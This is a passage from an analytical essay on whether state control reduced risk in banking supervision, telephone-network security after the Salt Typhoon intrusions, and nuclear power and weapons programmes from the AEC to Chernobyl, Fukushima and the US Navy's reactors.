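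Bank runs can still happen when deposit insurance is incomplete. In 2007 Britain's scheme fully protected only the first £2,000 of a person's savings and 90% of the next £33,000. That September customers queued outside branches of the mortgage lender Northern Rock, and the queues disappeared within days of the government's promise to protect all their money. Later runs in the United States fit the same pattern, since Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly uninsured companies and Bear Stearns's lenders had no insurance at all.

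The insurance can also encourage banks to take more risk. In 1980 Congress raised the limit from $40,000 to $100,000 and began to loosen the rules on how savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgages, could use deposits. Regulators let many insolvent associations stay open, which gave their owners a strong incentive to gamble on recovery. More than a thousand failed between 1986 and 1995, and taxpayers lost about $124 billion. The economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely where governments had explicit deposit insurance, especially where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. Some countries may have adopted insurance because their banks were already shaky, which could explain part of this correlation. A later study of banks in 96 countries found that banks in countries with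 more generous insurance were riskier before the 2008 crisis but safer during it.

Deposit insurance made one kind of disaster, runs by ordinary savers, less likely and probably less severe. It also encouraged banks to take more risk, which supervisors and capital rules then had to contain.

The state's effect since 2008 is easiest to see in bank capital. International rules had effectively required banks to have common equity, the highest-quality capital, worth only 2% of their risk-weighted assets. The Basel III rules, agreed after the crisis, raised this to 7% including a buffer, with more for the largest banks. At the big American banks in the Fed's stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession, the ratio rose from about 5% in early 2009 to about 12% at the end of 2017, as common equity grew by roughly $800 billion. Some banks would have rebuilt capital anyway because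 investors had become nervous, but few would have gone so far, judging by how hard the industry lobbied against the requirements.

In 2010 the Basel Committee, the international body of bank regulators, estimated that raising banks' capital ratio from 7% to 8% would cut the yearly chance of a banking crisis in a country from about 4.6% to 3%. Òscar Jordà and colleagues later studied 17 rich countries back to 1870 and found no sign that higher capital made crises less likely, though countries with better-capitalized banks recovered faster afterwards. The historical data could mislead, because investors and regulators may demand more capital from banks that look dangerous. Still, the evidence that higher capital makes crises less severe is stronger than the evidence that it makes them less likely. The one big test, the 2020 pandemic, is hard to interpret because large banks kept lending while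 governments were spending trillions to keep the banks' borrowers solvent.

A capital rule also depends on what it counts, and in each of the following cases supervisors were enforcing a standard that measured the wrong thing. Lockhart gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac their top grade for capital two months before the government took them over. Bear Stearns met its capital standard in its final week. In August 2022 the Fed gave Silicon Valley Bank its highest rating for capital, although the rules let the bank leave out losses on securities it had not sold. The rules before 2019 would have made it count some of those losses, which would have lowered its reported capital by $1.9 billion that December.

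### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

Bowman concludes from Silicon Valley Bank's failure that supervisors should look at fewer things. In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, she said that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The Fed issued operating principles in October 2025 that tell examiners to concentrate on risks that could make a bank fail. It then began reviewing its open findings to turn the less important ones into non-binding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). Fannie Mae's case supports part of this reasoning, since OFHEO focused much of its effort on accounting faults while the guarantees got riskier.

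The Fed has also reduced the attention it can give banks by cutting its supervision division by about 30%. It is reviewing more than one set of thresholds, and Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that banks will need to be bigger before tougher standards apply. The 2023 reviewers criticized the same kind of change, although Bowman also proposes to adjust the limits every five years for inflation and economic growth, which is reasonable in itself. Regulators loosened a separate limit on the largest banks' total borrowing, which they estimate lowers the capital required of the parent companies by less than 2%. The Fed will now average two years of stress-test results when it sets each bank's extra capital, which will make the requirement steadier and slower to respond to bad news.

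Other changes could strengthen control. The Fed is reorganizing supervision into five regions with one leader each, which would address the confusion over who decides. Since September, examiners have also had to report monthly to senior officials on any problem where they were unsure whether to act. At Silicon Valley Bank, such a report might have forced a decision in the spring of 2022. Whether these reports force decisions now depends partly on how safe examiners feel. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, senators have asked Bowman about reports that she pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained. These claims are unproven, but if they are true, examiners have a new reason to think that doing nothing is safer.

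## Why did state-directed telephone networks stay open to foreign spies?

Governments direct telephone companies about as closely as they direct banks. An American carrier needs licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its radio frequencies, permission to carry international calls, and approval for any merger that transfers those licences. The FCC can attach conditions, such as covering a certain share of the population by a deadline. A committee led by the Justice Department reviews foreign investors. The FCC cancelled China Telecom's right to operate in the country in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022, both on national-security grounds. In much of Europe, the state owned the telephone network until the 1980s or 1990s.

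Governments also decide some of what carriers must build. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American carriers to design their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a customer's calls and see whom the customer phones. The FCC extended the duty to broadband and internet phone companies in 2005. Police cannot dictate the design, and a carrier that follows its industry's published technical standard complies with the law. But carriers had little commercial reason to build wiretap systems, so the existence of these systems is good evidence of state control.

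Section 105, CALEA's security clause, has a narrow purpose. It requires a carrier to ensure that any tap inside its switching premises starts only with lawful authority and the involvement of one of its own employees. The FCC's rules for this clause require carriers to supervise their staff, keep records of taps and file their procedures, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office. These rules protect customers from a corrupt employee or a police officer without a warrant. The FCC set no general standard for defending the rest of the network against foreign hackers.

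### Greece, 2004–2005

Anyone who gets into a wiretap system built for the police can use it too. Around the time of the Athens Olympics in 2004, somebody began secretly copying the calls of more than 100 Vodafone Greece customers, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. The Swedish company Ericsson had made the network's switches and built interception functions into them, as many governments required. Vodafone Greece had not bought the software for managing and auditing those functions, so the intruders could use them without leaving the normal records. Vodafone removed the intruders' software in March 2005, after Ericsson found it.

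The Greek public learned of the tapping in February 2006, and that December Greece's communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Greek investigators came to suspect American intelligence, and in 2015 they obtained an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official.

The network probably stayed open because nobody in the government thought such an attack was likely or knew that the switches made it possible. Officials' indifference to the victims cannot explain this case, because the victims included the head of the government. In the earlier inequality, *w* was close to 1.

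### What Salt Typhoon took

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state, a group investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American internet providers. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

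Press accounts went further, saying the hackers had reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, also says they gained access to CALEA requests. A foreign intelligence service with that information could work out which of its agents the FBI was watching. CALEA cannot explain the whole loss, though, because carriers keep call records for their own purposes.

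Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, says the hackers breached at least nine American telecom providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) also names Viasat, Charter and Windstream. Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cybersecurity division, told The Washington Post in August 2025 that the group had hacked at least 200 American companies, not only telecom providers. The FBI also notified at least 600 organizations that the hackers had shown interest in their systems, according to DiMolfetta's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says*. The NSA linked the activity to three Chinese companies that supply China's Ministry of State Security and its army.

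In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, another senior FBI cyber official, said that more than 80 countries had been affected and that the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", as CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reports. AT&T and Verizon had said at the end of 2024 that they had contained the intrusion, but Senator Maria Cantwell disputes that the carriers have fully removed the hackers. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, she pointed out that the FCC itself had admitted in a draft order that attackers were still exploiting some of the weaknesses.

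Machtinger also said that the hackers got in through basic vulnerabilities and generally did not need secret flaws or advanced tools. Known precautions would therefore have reduced the risk at fairly low cost. Carriers had limited reason to take them, because espionage mostly harms the government and customers, who cannot see how well a carrier defends itself.

A report commissioned by CISA and finished in June 2022 warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years, until a lawsuit by EPIC forced its release. Earlier publication probably would not have prevented the hacks, though Senator Ron Wyden told Bloomberg, Gallagher's news agency, that it would have given Congress time to do so by requiring security standards. American and allied agencies date the wider Chinese campaign to at least 2021, before the report. Two former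 officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses described in the report for early reconnaissance, but not to get into the networks. Congress also passed no compulsory standards after the hack itself, which was a much stronger warning than any report.

### Hearings, sanctions and a disbanded board

Salt Typhoon got plenty of attention. Several congressional committees held hearings, and officials called it one of the worst espionage cases in American history. The Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, one of the three Chinese companies, in January 2025. Sanctions can freeze assets and deter business partners, but they don't strengthen an American carrier's defences, and a contractor to Chinese intelligence may have little to lose in the United States. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had shelved plans to sanction the Ministry of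 State Security to protect a trade truce with China.

The government also lost its best means of finding out what had gone wrong. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modeled on the board that investigates air crashes. Its members were officials and private experts. It could not compel witnesses, but in 2024 it published a harsh account of Microsoft's security failures. It had begun to review Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of its advisory committees, including this board, in the first days of President Trump's second term. The board never finished the review. Air-crash investigators have reduced risk partly by publishing causes that every airline can learn from, but telephone carriers got no such account of Salt Typhoon.

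Washington was much more willing to act against Chinese companies. In December 2024, with Salt Typhoon in the news, Congress added about $3 billion to a programme that pays small carriers to remove Chinese equipment. In July 2026 the FCC planned to extend its list of banned equipment to components, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*. These measures address the real risk that a supplier might help its government spy, but the Salt Typhoon hackers also got into Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, which are American companies.

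Control over Chinese companies was also incomplete. A House investigation found that three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite the federal crackdown (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). The bipartisan report ties these footholds to Salt Typhoon (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). As evidence of a link, DiMolfetta reports that one of the networks appeared in routes to the group's servers, which is suggestive but does not show that the carrier took part.

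### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

The FCC made the only serious attempt to require better security across the industry. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, it ruled that section 105 of CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It listed basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login, and said that failing to fix known flaws would appear to break the law. It also proposed rules requiring a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite firms, to write and follow security plans.

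In February, three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. On 20 November, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to do so and also dropped the proposed rules. Its order, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), gives legal and practical reasons.

The legal case for withdrawing the ruling is fairly strong. Section 105 refers to taps inside a carrier's "switching premises", but the ruling applied it to the entire company. The majority added that courts generally take "interception" to mean capturing a message as it travels, so a duty to prevent interception would not cover stored data. It also held that the FCC cannot enforce CALEA without first adopting rules, and complained that its predecessors had not asked for public comment. But the proposed rules would have gone out for comment, and the majority dropped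 those too, because it opposed a single rule for every kind of company.

The majority argued that the ruling required carriers to prevent every intrusion without identifying the most important weaknesses, and put the same burden on a small rural company as on Verizon. Carriers might then spend money on compliance that would be better spent defending against the most likely attacks. When carriers quickly told federal agencies what they had found, the agencies could help others expel the hackers, but a company that fears punishment may talk to its lawyers first. Carr said officials had told him in January that the ruling would discourage this cooperation. According to the order, carriers had since agreed to fix old equipment faster, review who has access to their systems and share more information. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade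 associations welcomed the vote and said companies needed to stay agile against complex threats.

Machtinger gave the best independent support for this argument when he said companies that worked with federal agencies early had been the most successful at limiting the damage. But better-run companies may also be quicker to call the FBI, so cooperation might not have caused their success.

T-Mobile shows that a carrier can defend itself without a federal mandate. SC Media reports that in 2024 the company's security chief and three colleagues cut a cable at a data centre to expel the hackers. T-Mobile says it stopped them before they reached customers' calls, voicemails or texts, although TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that the company gives too little detail for outsiders to check. T-Mobile also says the attackers came in through another provider's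 connection. Even a careful carrier can therefore be exposed by a careless one, which is an argument for a minimum standard.

The main weakness in the majority's case is that carriers had already cooperated voluntarily for years before the hack, sitting on advisory councils and sharing threat information with the government. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, said that if voluntary cooperation were enough, the FCC would not have been meeting in the wake of Salt Typhoon. She added that without a rule, nobody would have a standard for judging a carrier after the next breach. The majority's evidence of improvement came largely from a letter in which the industry's lawyers said that "some" carriers had made changes where practical. According to the order, the hackers also exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the January ruling had told carriers to fix.

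None of this proves that the ruling would have made the networks safer. It lasted ten months, and the FCC may have had no way to enforce it. The failure of the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks is not conclusive evidence either, since the FCC keeps its other powers over carriers.

The FCC does use mandates in narrower fields. In June 2026 it required participants in the emergency-alert systems to use strong passwords and firewalls and to install security updates promptly, and tightened the licensing of some undersea cables, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). The FCC expects the cable rule to cost $28.5 million at first and $10.7 million a year after that, according to GAO, and judged the benefits to be far larger. Carr's majority would say that these rules rest on clear legal authority and address specific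 threats. Still, the emergency-alert rules make it hard to argue that password rules are useless in principle.

In July 2026 GAO decided that the reversal was a rule, which the FCC should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The decision does not restore the January ruling. It gives Congress a faster way to strike down the reversal, but doing so would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

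Congress has so far preferred the voluntary approach. A bill by Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz would create a working group of officials and companies to write voluntary best practices within 18 months and offer optional certification. Cruz argues that rigid mandates "quickly become outdated" (quoted in Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Starks also reports that some cyber officials blame public apathy for the lack of momentum behind stronger rules, which fits Downs's issue-attention cycle. *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the bill cleared a Senate committee on 18 November 2026 while Democrats boycotted the session, leaving its fate uncertain.

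### Britain: inspection, then duties

Britain first tried inspection. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the equipment and software it sold to British carriers. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and from 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official oversaw its work. In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that the arrangement had dealt with the risks to national security. A year later it reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, and no material progress on the problems it had raised in 2018.

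British officials blamed the defects on careless engineering, not on the Chinese state, but any skilled attacker might exploit them. In the terms used by Hood and his colleagues, the centre was a good detector with no effector, because its inspectors could describe the faults but could not make Huawei write better software. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements.

In July 2020 the British government told carriers to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. It acted mainly because new American export controls had cut Huawei off from the chips it used, which would make its future products harder to assess. The order is a clear case of control, because BT had estimated that even an earlier, partial limit on Huawei would cost it £500 million and was unlikely to have gone further on its own. The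 effect on the risk is harder to judge, since other manufacturers' equipment can have flaws too. The switches in Athens came from Ericsson, one of the main alternatives to Huawei.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires carriers, whoever made their equipment, to identify and reduce the risk of security breaches and to prepare for those that happen. Regulations and a code of practice set out the measures, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can inspect companies and fine them up to 10% of their turnover. The Act therefore combines a standard, a way to check it and a penalty, which the FCC's ruling did not clearly do. It also gives larger carriers earlier deadlines than smaller ones, which addresses part of the American complaint about treating every company alike.

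The Act's effect on breaches is still largely unknown. The largest carriers had to complete the first measures by the end of March 2024, and their last deadline is in March 2028. Carriers must tell Ofcom about serious breaches, but Ofcom does not normally publish the details, so a fall in their number might never become public. In January 2026 The Telegraph reported that Chinese hackers had got into the phones of senior Downing Street aides between 2021 and 2024. Most of that period came before the first deadline, so the report, even if accurate, is little evidence of whether the Act works.

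## What did state ownership of nuclear technology do for safety?

Nuclear technology is a harder test of whether state control reduces risk than banking or telephone service. Banks and telephone carriers are mostly private companies that can resist the officials who supervise them, but states owned nearly all nuclear technology in its early decades. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly, and the Soviet state owned every reactor and bomb it built.

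### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly and let private companies build power stations. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change mainly to fear of losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union, since nobody urgently needed the electricity. The 1954 Act gave the AEC three jobs, which were making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, official historians of the agency that later took over the safety work, conclude that these jobs "proved to be incompatible".

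AEC officials worried more about regulating too much than too little. In 1955 commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that unnecessary rules would kill the new industry at birth. A year later a group of electricity companies asked to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations about its safety, but the AEC granted the construction permit. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

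A bigger problem appeared as ordinary reactors grew. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold in any radioactive material that escaped from it. The ACRS warned that molten fuel in a large reactor might burn through the floor, and an AEC task force agreed in 1967 that containment could fail. Public safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at a realistic scale. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho but diverted money from it to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break in the pipe without reaching the core.

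The test rig was a poor model of a real reactor, so the results did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept them from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wanted President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The AEC did act on the danger in June 1971, when it issued interim rules that would force some plants to reduce their power. But Walker and Wellock think that it acted hastily to prevent licensing delays, which supported its critics' claim that it put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety.

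The AEC's budget also favored development over regulation. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the AEC spent $9 million on regulating civilian nuclear power in 1969, or 3.8% of its combined spending on developing and regulating reactors. By 1974 the share had risen to 14%, so criticism was already having some effect, but the committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished".

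Congress broke up the AEC partly because of this conflict of interest and partly because of an energy shortage. Nixon wanted one organization to lead energy research, and in November 1973, a few weeks after Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States, he asked Congress to handle that proposal separately so that it would pass quickly. His bill would have kept the AEC's regulatory division intact under a new name, but the Senate committee redesigned it and gave the new regulator its own safety researchers. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened for reasons that had little to do with reactor safety. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January, and the promotional work eventually passed to the Department of Energy.

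Separating promotion from regulation did not quickly make reactors safe. In March 1979, half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, although the containment held. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived at the NRC, which had inherited most of its staff from the AEC. American reactors became much more reliable after the accident, partly because of INPO, the industry's self-policing body.

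The NRC also had no licensing power over the government's weapons programme. The Department of Energy ran the bomb factories and supervised itself. At Hanford, in Washington State, tanks of radioactive waste leaked into the ground, and the department estimates that the remaining clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Accidents with nuclear weapons

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, while carrying two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each. One of them went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the government's Sandia laboratory, concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could credibly have bypassed the switch. The switch worked, so the accident can also be seen as a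 success for the bomb's designers, but they had not meant to depend on a single part.

Five years later a B-52 collided with a tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. The US Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. In January 1968 a cabin fire forced a crew to abandon a B-52 near Thule air base in Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs detonated on the sea ice. Both bombers belonged to a programme that kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, so that a Soviet attack could not destroy them on the ground.

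The Air Force stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these flights almost immediately after Thule. State ownership clearly reduced the risk, since the government could end the practice with one order. The order also sacrificed little by then, because the United States had enough missiles in silos and submarines to deter an attack without the flights, so *a* · *B* in the earlier inequality had shrunk.

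The missiles brought risks too. In September 1980 a technician working on a Titan II near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing an airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead hundreds of feet from the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This is only weak evidence that the risk per accident was low. If each accident had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would be about a 72% chance that none of the 32 did. At 5% per accident, the chance of no explosion would still be about 19%. The record rules out, with reasonable confidence, only a chance above about 9% per accident. The evidence is weaker still because several early accidents involved bombs without their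 nuclear cores installed.

Locks on warheads are meant to prevent unauthorized use. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and were alarmed by how little prevented allied pilots from using American bombs without permission. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, resisted locks because they might stop a weapon from working in a war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the command kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. The Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable control until 1997.

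Protection against accidental explosions also spread slowly. After the crashes of the 1960s, Sandia's engineers designed components that would isolate a warhead's firing circuits in a crash or a fire. The first bomb with the full design entered service in 1977, yet a panel of physicists told Congress in December 1990 that many weapons still lacked modern safety features. The government had complete control over these weapons, but the officers in charge of them gave more weight to the risk that a bomb might fail in wartime than to the risk of an accident.

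### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used this history to compare two theories about organizations that handle dangerous technology. High-reliability theory came largely from Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They argued that an organization can operate with very few serious failures if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people to act correctly without waiting for orders, and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theory came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote after Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unforeseeable ways and failures spread too fast to stop, and that extra safety devices can make this worse by adding interactions.

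Sagan thought nuclear weapons should be a favourable case for high-reliability theory. Leaders cared a great deal about avoiding an accidental war, money was plentiful, soldiers followed strict discipline, and there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. But declassified files recorded many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway believing war had started. An officer drove towards them, flashing his headlights to stop them.

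Thule shows how a backup can create a new danger. The B-52 was watching an early-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it. An accidental nuclear explosion beside the radar would have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, which would have looked exactly like a Soviet attack to Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska. Sagan also found that the military learned little from such events. Secrecy kept outsiders from studying them, and officers often blamed individuals or treated a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked.

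Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, and his colleagues replied that they had described conditions that help organizations avoid failure and had not promised that it would never happen. They also saw the two theories as more complementary than Sagan did. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between the theories, since the officer at Volk Field could illustrate either a fragile system or a well-trained one. Sagan's cases are still strong evidence that state ownership, secrecy and military discipline did not make the danger negligible.

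### Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, built, operated and regulated its nuclear power stations. After a reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the cause was an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations by its operators. An advisory group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, at first accepted this explanation. After two Soviet committees published more about the reactor's design, the group gave the design more weight in its 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident*.

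The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that drive the reaction, so in some conditions boiling raised the power, which boiled more water. Operators were supposed to stop the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core, but the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. A length of graphite hung below each rod, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it when the rod was fully out. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water aside and briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core, so an emergency stop could speed the reactor up.

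Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered a dangerous flaw in the RBMK reactor's design in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and said he would correct the design, but he made no changes, and the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended. People apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators at Chernobyl also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor, which had pointed to the RBMK's weaknesses.

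On the night of the accident, the operators were running a test at 200 megawatts of heat because they could not get the reactor up to the planned 700. They had broken a rule by pulling almost all the rods out, but nobody had told them that the rule existed mainly because the boiling effect became far stronger with so few rods in the core. The IAEA group is not certain what started the power surge, though it thinks that inserting the rods was probably decisive. It still blames the operators for changing the test plan on the spot.

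The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, reports that two workers died on the night of the accident and 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks. It also cites a UN committee's figure of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments projected that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation.

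The Soviet regulator had approved the RBMK although it fell well short of the country's own design standards. The IAEA group concluded that the regulator was not independent and could not counter pressure to produce electricity. After the explosion, the Soviet authorities modified every remaining RBMK, cutting the control rod insertion time to 12 seconds, replacing the rods, adding a faster shutdown system and setting a minimum power for steady operation. The state could have ordered these changes in 1983, when it had the same powers over the same plants. A regulator outside the chain of command might have forced the decision, although any Soviet agency would have struggled to shut down a large share of the country's nuclear electricity.

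### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear plants belonged mostly to private companies, but the state directed the industry. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promoted nuclear power, and the safety regulator, NISA, was part of the same ministry. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and a tsunami then flooded the backup generators. The plant had no power to pump cooling water, and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

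*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade". The commission, appointed by the Japanese parliament, interviewed 1,167 people and used its legal powers to obtain documents that the nuclear regulator, NISA, had withheld. NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this and gave no specific instructions. NISA had also told plant operators that they need not plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for this exemption. American regulators had ordered plants to prepare for similar losses after the attacks of September 2001. The commission thought that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed those measures on and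 TEPCO had adopted them.

The commission blamed "regulatory capture", which it attributed partly to a lack of expertise at NISA. But the government and the industry influenced each other. TEPCO relied on METI to take final responsibility, while the companies' trade federation weakened NISA's rules. The government had firm control over whether Japan built nuclear plants but much less over their safety.

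The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority, and wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. The Onagawa plant is evidence against this. It was closer to the epicentre and under the same regulator, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. TEPCO chose to build on low ground at Fukushima, and officials let that decision stand. In 2012 Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new agency outside METI, and the agency made every plant meet stricter standards before restarting.

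### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. By its own count, it has logged more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so he both built reactors and judged whether they were safe, which on paper was the same conflict of interest that discredited the AEC.

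Rickover chose cautious designs with large safety margins. He interviewed every officer who applied to the programme, and captains had to write to him directly about problems with their reactors. His engineers worked in the shipyards and reported to him, and teams from outside each ship examined its crew. He also sent new designs to the ACRS and later the NRC for review, though their advice did not bind him. His successors serve eight-year terms, which protects them from short-term pressure and lets them see the results of their decisions.

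Naval Reactors also had different incentives from the AEC. The AEC wanted a nuclear industry to grow, and every safety rule made growth slower and more expensive. Naval Reactors had one customer with a large budget and no competitors selling cheaper reactors. A warship with an unsafe reactor would also have been useless, because crews sleep a few metres from the reactor and foreign governments would refuse to let the ship into their ports. In terms of the inequality, a safeguard cost the programme relatively little, and the people who ran it bore much of the loss from an accident.

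The Soviet Navy is the best available comparison, since it was also military, secret and state-owned, and its nuclear fleet was of broadly similar size. In 1961 a cooling leak on the submarine K-19 killed eight of its crew within weeks. In 1968 a reactor accident on K-27 killed nine men. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten. Both navies were state-owned, so the difference in safety must come from how each designed its reactors, trained its crews and weighed safety against speed.

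The US Navy's record is limited evidence that state ownership made reactors safer. Five power-reactor cores melted or exploded at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a 17% chance of no such accident in its 7,000 reactor-years. Naval reactors are also smaller and usually run well below full power, which makes them easier to cool. Most of the detail is secret, so outsiders depend on the Navy's own account.

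Protecting the reactor could also endanger the crew. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. The Navy's investigators thought that seawater from a failed pipe had probably caused the reactor to shut down automatically, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The Navy later shortened the restart procedure.

Whether Naval Reactors reduced risk depends on what it is compared with. It created a small risk of a reactor accident that would not have existed without nuclear ships, but it almost certainly saved lives compared with a nuclear fleet run the way the Soviet Navy ran its own.

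### The spread of nuclear weapons

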